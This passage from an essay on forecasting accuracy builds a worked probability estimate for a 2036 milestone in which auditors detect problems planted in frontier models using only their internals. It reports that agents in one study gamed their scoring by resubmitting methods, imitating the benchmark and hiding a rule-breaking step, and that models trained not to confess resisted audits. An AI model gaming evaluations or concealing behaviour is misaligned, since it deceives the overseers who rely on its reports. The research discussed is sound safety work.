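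Open Philanthropy's staff make predictions about the grants they recommend, such as whether a group will have staff in two more European countries by a set date. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) found no clear relationship between the accuracy of these predictions and how far ahead they were made. The 743 predictions that staff had marked true or false had a Brier score of 0.217, slightly better than always saying 50%. However, only 13% of the organisation's predictions were made four or more years ahead, staff usually scored their own, and another 487 were overdue for scoring.

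Prieto suggests that staff avoided long-range questions that looked hopeless. Results from other forecasting projects fit this explanation. In the Good Judgment Project, a tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, forecasters answer questions chosen by other people, and accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead. It falls less on Metaculus, where members write most of the questions. On PredictionBook, where people forecast whatever they like, longer-range forecasts are more accurate. Comparing accuracy across time ranges is therefore a weaker test of how hard the future is to predict when forecasters have more freedom to choose their questions.

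### Ten to 25 years ahead

Muehlhauser searched for evidence on longer forecasts in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019), and concluded that past attempts teach us little. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without defining "reliable". By contrast, anyone can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. (It reached about 370.)

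Even the precise forecasts seldom came with probabilities. Researchers also rarely had a simple baseline, such as extending a trend, so they couldn't tell hard forecasts from easy ones. Forecasters had little reason to be careful when nobody planned to check their work. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of old forecasts, but it treated each one as a prediction of when something would first happen, which produced some strange verdicts.

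Muehlhauser thought Tetlock's projects came closest to the evidence he wanted, although most questions in the Good Judgment Project lasted only one to six months. About a year before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were on the right side of 50% no more often than if they had guessed. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance at that point, and were about as accurate as they were four months before the close. Tetlock had written that experts' accuracy in an earlier project "declined toward chance five years out", but Muehlhauser checked the published scores and found a smaller decline than he had assumed.

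That earlier project also included some 25-year forecasts, the last of which came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024). Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 had estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about borders and secession.

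The table combines the nuclear forecasts from both years. The forecasters' scores come from the straight line that Tetlock and colleagues fitted to the results.

| Years ahead | New nuclear powers, out of 42 cases | Brier score for always giving the base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

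Non-experts' Brier scores, which rise as accuracy falls, doubled between 5-year and 25-year forecasts, and experts' scores tripled. But the score for always giving the base rate rose more than fourfold, because a longer period gives more countries time to change. Compared with that benchmark, both groups did better at 10 and 25 years than at five. The benchmark is hard to beat because it uses base rates nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. A rising Brier score alone therefore doesn't show that forecasters lost skill.

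Errors on the border questions grew about 2.5 times as fast, and experts (average score 0.097) did no better than non-experts (0.092). How fast accuracy falls seems to depend heavily on the subject and on whether expertise helps to predict it.

This is encouraging for long-range forecasting, but the evidence is slight. Only 15 of the participants counted as nuclear experts. All five successes in the last row come from three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea), two of which appear in both years. If a nuclear war had broken out during the period, the experts' advantage would have disappeared. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters "a sporting chance". Fewer than a quarter of the borders changed in 25 years, whereas the best score on the MATH benchmark rose from 7% to 50% in under a year.

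Forecasters can also make mistakes by not adjusting their probabilities for longer periods. Someone who sees a 10% chance of an event in the next five years, and expects the risk to stay constant, should give it 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people underestimate how quickly such risks add up. A forecaster with a sound five-year estimate may therefore give a ten-year estimate that is too low.

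### Science-fiction writers and futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He wrote on his blog Cold Takes that he wanted people who had thought seriously about developments somewhat like AI and who weren't famous for having been right. Arb used only their nonfiction. Leech (2022) concludes in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky was a little more positive and called his post *The track record of futurists seems fine*.

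The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict when he tried to grade the predictions of eight people from Wikipedia's list of futurists. Five had made predictions that were too vague, too few or too far in the future to score. The other three scored 10% (Patrick Dixon), 7% (Ray Kurzweil) and 3% (Michio Kaku).

Kurzweil claims to have been right 86% of the time. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated that figure and cited Wikipedia's list of predictions, which Luu graded as 7% correct. Two readings of one list can therefore differ by 79 percentage points, so any hit rate for futurists is hard to trust unless the judgment on each prediction is public.

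Many of Kurzweil's errors came from extrapolating growth that he had overstated. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year per year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year per year. By Luu's figures, the actual rise was about 0.2 years per year in the US and 0.3 worldwide.

For contrast, Luu graded two people he remembered as good forecasters. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50% and the economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%. But Caplan mostly bet against other people's rash predictions, which is easier than making bold ones. Luu credits the better forecasters with deep knowledge of their subject and a habit of learning from mistakes. He may be right, but he chose them because they had done well, so their records don't show how often people with those qualities fail.

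### Ninety-percent intervals for 2027 and 2030

Some forecasts prove overconfident before their dates arrive. In late 2024 the AI security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. When the answer was a quantity, he asked each reader for a range they were 90% sure would contain it.

*AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) describes a question in which readers predicted what percentage of other participants the best AI system would beat in competitive programming. Readers could have been certain of success by answering "0 to 100", but their ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half of them can contain the result, whatever it is.

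The ranges alone are enough to show overconfidence. Suppose five people give 90% ranges of 50–70, 60–80, 75–90, 85–95 and 92–99. No number lies in more than two of these ranges, so at least three people will be wrong. On a single question, that might be bad luck, because even well-calibrated people sometimes miss together. Bad luck can't explain it on question after question, since 90% ranges should contain the answer nine times out of ten on average. Carlini reports that the overconfidence was consistent across all his questions.

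We can't tell from the ranges who is overconfident, or whether readers expect too much or too little of AI. The group's combined forecast could still turn out well, because the disagreement that makes individuals look bad also widens the group's range. Carlini saw overconfidence both in people who expected AI to put everyone out of work and in people who dismissed it as a fad.

Lack of practice may explain part of it. Dillon found that the least active PredictionBook users were badly overconfident. Events they gave an 80–90% chance happened only 50–60% of the time. People who had made more than 100 predictions were much better calibrated, although they may have been better from the start.

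### Scored ten-year forecasts about AI

Very few long-range forecasts on any subject have both a probability and a known outcome. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight questions on the site for which forecasts made five years before the outcome could be scored. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on AI progress that included questions reaching more than six years ahead, but those could not have come due by June 2023, when Prieto finished his analysis.

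The main evidence on ten-year AI forecasts is the 2016 survey of researchers, whose forecasts scored worse after ten years than after five and a half. Older ten-year predictions, such as Herbert Simon's, did not include probabilities. Interpretability has no scored ten-year forecasts. The best-graded set in that field, ten predictions by Stephen Casper, covered the next 16 days.

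## How should a ten-year estimate be built today?

Without a scored record to learn from, a forecaster in December 2026 has no proven method to copy. A sensible approach is to write the criterion first, start from past cases, adjust for what researchers can do now, and show every step so that other people can change it. Take this milestone:

> Before the end of 2036, auditors who see only a frontier model's internals find at least 90% of deliberately planted problems in a blind test repeated by an outside body.

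### What each word is for

"Before the end of 2036" avoids the ambiguity of Amodei's "by 2027". "Auditors" can be people or AI systems, because the forecast is about what can be found in a model, regardless of who finds it.

The requirement that auditors "see only" the model's "internals" is the hardest to enforce. Without it, auditors could succeed just by talking to the model, which has so far worked better than interpretability in some audits. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it and read its answers, so the organisers should keep the model on their own computers. Auditors may inspect the weights, and the activations on a fixed collection of texts, but may not write prompts or read replies.

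"Frontier" means that the model ranked in the top ten on a named public index in the year before the test. The problems are "deliberately planted" so that the organisers have an answer key. To "find" a problem, auditors must describe it well enough for a judge to match it to the key, and they get one answer per model. Some of the models should have no planted problem, and auditors may flag no more than 5% of those, so that they can't pass by reporting problems in every model.

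"At least 90%" means little if the test is small. Auditors who can find only 80% of problems would still find 18 or more out of 20 about 21% of the time. Requiring a "repeated" result lowers their chance of passing both times to about 4%. With 100 planted problems, they would have less than a 1% chance of passing even once. "Blind" means that auditors don't know which models have problems or what kinds to expect, and "by an outside body" prevents a company from publishing only its best attempt. If nobody runs the test, the answer counts as no.

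### Two reference classes and a view of current progress

Davidson's rule for events without precedent gives the first two inputs. Under the rule, someone who would have given the problem a 1% chance of being solved in its first year should, after 11 years without success, give it an 8% chance over the next ten. Someone who would have started at 50% should give it 45%. The 8% is close to the result for ambitious technologies, and the 45% to the result for benchmarks.

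Each class fits part of the milestone. The test has an answer key and a score, like a benchmark, so companies can practise on it. But unlike most benchmarks, it requires reading a hidden plan from a network's weights, which no human expert can yet do. Using both classes keeps the disagreement between them visible.

Neither class accounts for how the research is going, so the third input is a judgement about current progress. Today's audits fall far short of the milestone. In *AuditBench*, the AI investigator's success varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, and training models not to confess made them harder still to audit.

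That variation makes 90% a demanding threshold. If half of the planted problems are easy and auditors find 95% of them, they must find 85% of the hard ones to reach 90%. But ten years is a long time in a field where the most popular tools have changed every year or two, and AI agents can now do much of the routine work. An optimistic forecaster might settle on 60%.

The 8%, 45% and 60% are illustrations, chosen to show how the method works. A reader who disagrees with them should substitute others.

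### Combining the inputs

The simplest way to combine the three is to average them:

(8% + 45% + 60%) / 3 = 38%

The alternative is the geometric mean of odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 8% becomes 0.087, 45% becomes 0.818 and 60% becomes 1.5. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives

(0.087 × 0.818 × 1.5)^(1/3) = 0.474,

and converting back gives 0.474 / 1.474, or about 32%.

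The plain average is right when the inputs come from rival theories, exactly one of which is true. If a forecaster gives a one in three chance to each of three theories: that the milestone behaves like an ambitious technology, that it behaves like a benchmark, and that the progress view is correct, then the overall probability is the average of their three estimates, 38%. The geometric mean of odds suits several imperfect judgements of the same question, such as forecasts from three people who have read different evidence.

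The geometric mean and the plain average handle new evidence differently. Suppose a result should double everyone's odds. With the geometric mean, the forecaster gets 49% whether they update the three inputs before combining them or update the combined estimate of 32%. The plain average gives 51% if they update the inputs first and 55% if they update the combined estimate of 38%. If the inputs come from rival theories, 55% is correct, because the result also makes the more optimistic theories more likely to be true, so the forecaster has to give those theories more weight. The geometric mean may be more convenient for someone who wants to pool opinions without tracking such weights.

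The drawback of the geometric mean is that it is sensitive to extreme inputs. If the 8% were 1%, the plain average would fall only to 35%, but the geometric mean would fall to 19%. That larger drop is reasonable if whoever gave the 1% had strong evidence, but not if they were careless.

The two reference classes reflect rival theories about what kind of problem this is, and averaging them gives 26.5%. The progress view, at 60%, is a separate judgement based on different evidence. Pooling the two figures by odds, with two-thirds of the weight on the reference-class average, gives 37%. A working estimate of 35% is close enough to these results.

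### Changing the assumptions

A pooled number is worth little until the forecaster has tried to break it. This table changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Geometric mean of odds | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 38% |
| Lower the 8% to 3%, for a first-year chance of 1/300 | 25% | 36% |
| Lower the 45% to 32%, for 20 years of failure instead of 11 | 28% | 33% |
| Lower the progress view from 60% to 30% | 24% | 28% |
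| Leave out the progress view | 21% | 27% |
| Leave out the 8% | 53% | 53% |
| Allow a 20% chance that auditors could pass but nobody runs and repeats the test | 26% | 30% |

Changing the inputs moves the estimate by more than 30 percentage points, while changing the pooling method moves it by at most 11 in any row, so a forecaster's time is better spent on the inputs.

Equal weights for the two reference classes are also questionable. The assumptions behind the 8% estimate implied a 90% chance that 11 years would pass without success, while those behind the 45% estimate implied a chance of about 8%. Someone who considered the two classes equally plausible in 2015 should now favour the slower one by about 11 to 1, which would lower the estimate below the plain average of 27%. However, researchers have run blind audits of this kind only since about 2025, so the 11 years without success are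 weaker evidence about this milestone than the formula assumes.

The resulting estimate is about 35%, with a reasonable range of roughly 20% to 55%. People usually make their ranges too narrow, so the range of defensible answers is probably wider.

### AI systems that do research

All of this assumes that a year of research in the 2030s will produce about as much as a year in the past. That may be wrong, because AI systems are starting to do the research.

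In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on a problem close to interpretability. Working partly at Anthropic, they built automated alignment researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier results, propose a training method, write it up before seeing how it performed, train the model for about half an hour and submit it to a separate program for scoring.

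The best methods reduced all ten behaviours. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of experience, each spent up to eight hours developing ideas. Their ideas covered seven of the behaviours, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

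The comparison favours the agents. Unlike the humans, they could revise their methods after seeing scores. There were also about 150 agent methods and far fewer human ones, so luck would have raised the agents' best score more. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct contest.

An automated researcher could work towards the 2036 milestone in much the same way. It could plant problems in thousands of models, try to find them from the internals, and keep whatever tool scored best. But when Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. Auditing agents might similarly learn to recognise the traces left by one way of planting problems. Monitors also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. The agents resubmitted unchanged methods hoping for a luckier score, imitated the benchmark in their training data,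 or hid a step that broke the rules.

Agents did much worse without a score to optimise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 of access to Claude Opus 4.8, extra computing power and the open web. They did all the engineering without help. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

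According to the logs, the agents proposed directions much like those the human researchers had taken, but abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours, based on tests with small or artificial datasets. They asked AI reviewers for comments, and the reviewers found many of the faults that the humans later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of their Anthropic budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, working on one of the two questions with different software, failed in almost all the same ways.

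Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They might also have preferred their own approach. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. Still, the milestone probably needs both scored work, such as improving an auditing tool, and unscored work, since somebody may first have to invent a new way of explaining networks.

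The best evidence on the overall effect comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a smaller speed-up for the year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

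Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warned that its measure covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Faster progress in capabilities could even make the milestone harder to reach, because auditors in 2036 will have to examine the systems that exist by then, and interpretability may not have kept up.

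### Will the acceleration sustain itself?

A doubling of pace would matter much more if it led to further doublings. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when this would happen. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up even when developers stop adding people and computing power. In their model, this requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

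- how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort
- how much research effort grows when models become more capable
- how much more capable models become when algorithms improve

They put the first at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. Models gain about 6.5 points on it for every 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency. The second quantity must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

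Nobody has measured that figure well. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think four times is probably too high, but even a fourfold gain would be only about 9% per point. They conclude that the acceleration probably isn't self-sustaining yet, though the effect per point seems to be growing.

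This is compatible with METR's finding. As long as companies keep adding chips and staff, AI can speed up research a lot even if the process can't run on its own.

By the same arithmetic, staff would need to become roughly ten times as productive over those 16 points to reach the threshold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model put the gain at around 12 times in October. That doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the internal model is presumably more capable than Opus 4.8, which raises the required gain. METR also considered the answers very weak evidence because they came from informal polls and one person's speed-up isn't the company's. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and because people find it hard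 to judge such effects accurately.

Cunningham and colleagues also explain why an acceleration might stop. Suppose a project spends half its time on experiments and half on deciding what to try and whether the results mean anything. If AI makes the experiments 100 times faster, the whole project takes 50.5% as long, so it goes only about twice as fast. Any further gain has to come from the other half, which is where the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were weakest. Shortages of computing power, data or money could also stop an acceleration.

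### Deliberate slowing

Companies and governments may also choose to go slower. Anthropic, for example, recently postponed its next training run from November to January 2027. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by then. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

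Delaying the use of new models for capability research barely changes a forecast for 2036, but the accompanying rules could matter more. Mathur reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, so at that rate a wait of 60 to 90 days would keep its capability researchers one or two models behind.

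Anthropic's rule exempts safety research once a model is cleared for internal use. A slowdown with this exemption might make the 2036 milestone more likely, because auditors would have the newest AI assistants while the frontier moved more slowly. A broader slowdown that restricted computing power for everyone, or public opposition to new data centres, would probably make the milestone less likely.

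There are good reasons not to count on either. Amodei calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, so the delay can't be audited. The blogger accepts that there was some delay, because the company disclosed one of more than a month in its share prospectus in October, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

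### Two scenarios

Faster and slower research don't simply cancel out in a forecast. This example starts from the working estimate of 35% by 2036 and assumes a lognormal curve, a common choice for waiting times, with a median of just under 15 years. In the fast scenario, weighted at 45%, interpretability research moves at twice today's pace, so ten years achieve what would otherwise take 20. In the slow scenario, weighted at 55%, it moves at half today's pace, so ten years achieve what would otherwise take five.

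| | By the end of 2031 | By the end of 2036 | By the end of 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace throughout | 14% | 35% | 62% |
| Fast scenario | 35% | 62% | 84% |
| Slow scenario | 4% | 14% | 35% |
| Weighted average of fast and slow | 18% | 36% | 57% |

The ten-year figure hardly moves, because these weights were chosen to keep it steady, but the distribution gets wider. Success within five years becomes more likely, and so does a wait of more than 20 years. Their combined probability rises from 52% to 61%. Reporting only the ten-year figure of 36% would hide this change, which is a good reason to give probabilities for several dates.

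The ten-year figure depends on the weights. Giving the fast scenario 70% raises it to 48%, and giving it 20% lowers it to 24%. METR's estimate makes a doubling of the pace easy to imagine, although it concerned capabilities at one company. Halving the pace would take much more than a six-week delay. It might happen if laws limited AI-assisted research generally, or if companies moved most of their interpretability staff to more immediate problems. If the 60% for current progress already allows for better AI assistants, forecasters should lower it before adding a fast scenario, so that they don't count acceleration twice.

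### Is a number worth giving?

A sceptic could fairly say that this procedure turns guesses into a percentage. The inputs were invented, small changes to them move the result between 21% and 53%, and there is no track record of similar forecasts to show whether the method works. A precise-looking figure may also persuade people who would have questioned the guesses behind it. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not as point estimates to optimise around. Defence planners, for example, prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues also point out that a 20% chance of some event doesn't tell an official whether a particular policy would change that chance.

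These are strong objections to relying on the 35%, but weaker ones to calculating it. Planners can't prepare equally for every scenario, so they have to judge which ones deserve money. If they call a scenario "plausible", they are still giving it a rough probability, but one that nobody can score. The calculation also shows people where they disagree. Two forecasters at 25% and 50% can discover that they differ only about the reference class.

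Many decisions don't need a precise estimate. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on safeguards that would work even if nobody could read models' internals, and that these would save $3 billion if the milestone were missed. The safeguards are worth buying if the chance of missing it is above one in three. Estimates of success between 21% and 53% imply a 47% to 79% chance of missing it, so the safeguards are worth buying across the whole range. If they would save only $1.5 billion, the chance would have to exceed 67%, and they would be worth buying under some estimates but not others. The government should then do more research or look for an option that depends less on the forecast.

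Forecasters can use conditional questions to estimate what a policy would change. For example, they can estimate the chance of reaching the milestone if frontier companies must give outside auditors access to their models' weights, and the chance if they don't have to. The difference between the two estimates is more useful to an official than either alone.

### When to revise the estimate

Forecasters should decide in advance what would change their minds, as Christiano did before the Olympiad result. For the 2036 milestone, a useful halfway sign would be a blind test in which auditors use only a frontier model's internals to find at least half of the problems planted in it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance of seeing this by the end of 2030 if the milestone is going to be met, and a 30% chance if it isn't. A starting estimate of 35% is equivalent to odds of 0.54. If the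 sign appears, the forecaster multiplies those odds by 0.8/0.3, which raises the estimate to 59%. If it doesn't, the forecaster multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, which lowers the estimate to 13%.

| When | What to check | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Does Anthropic start its training run or delay it again? | Nothing for a few more weeks; more weight on slower research if other companies or lawmakers follow |
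| On publication | What does Anthropic's promised report on its own pace show? | More weight on the fast scenario if outsiders can check a continued speed-up |
| End of 2027 | Have auditors using only internals beaten an equally skilled team that only questions the model? | Raise the progress view if yes, lower it if no |
| Each new test like that of Kirgis and colleagues | Would the original researchers accept the agents' paper? | More weight on the fast scenario if they would |
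| Every year | Does each point on the capabilities index make research at least 15% more productive, by a measure other than staff surveys? | Rebuild the estimate if it does, because past rates would no longer be much of a guide |
| End of 2030 | Have auditors found half of the planted problems? | 59% if yes, 13% if no |

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised the company's report "in the coming weeks" in a statement of 5 November, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sarma and colleagues suggest two further triggers that would suit any long AI forecast: AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

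The estimate should also change as time passes without the milestone being reached. On the curve for today's pace, the milestone has a 14% chance of being reached by the end of 2031 and a 35% chance by the end of 2036. If it hasn't been reached by the end of 2031 and there has been no other news, the chance for the remaining five years is (35 − 14)/(100 − 14), or about 24%. A forecaster who still gives 35% at that point has become more optimistic and should be able to explain why.
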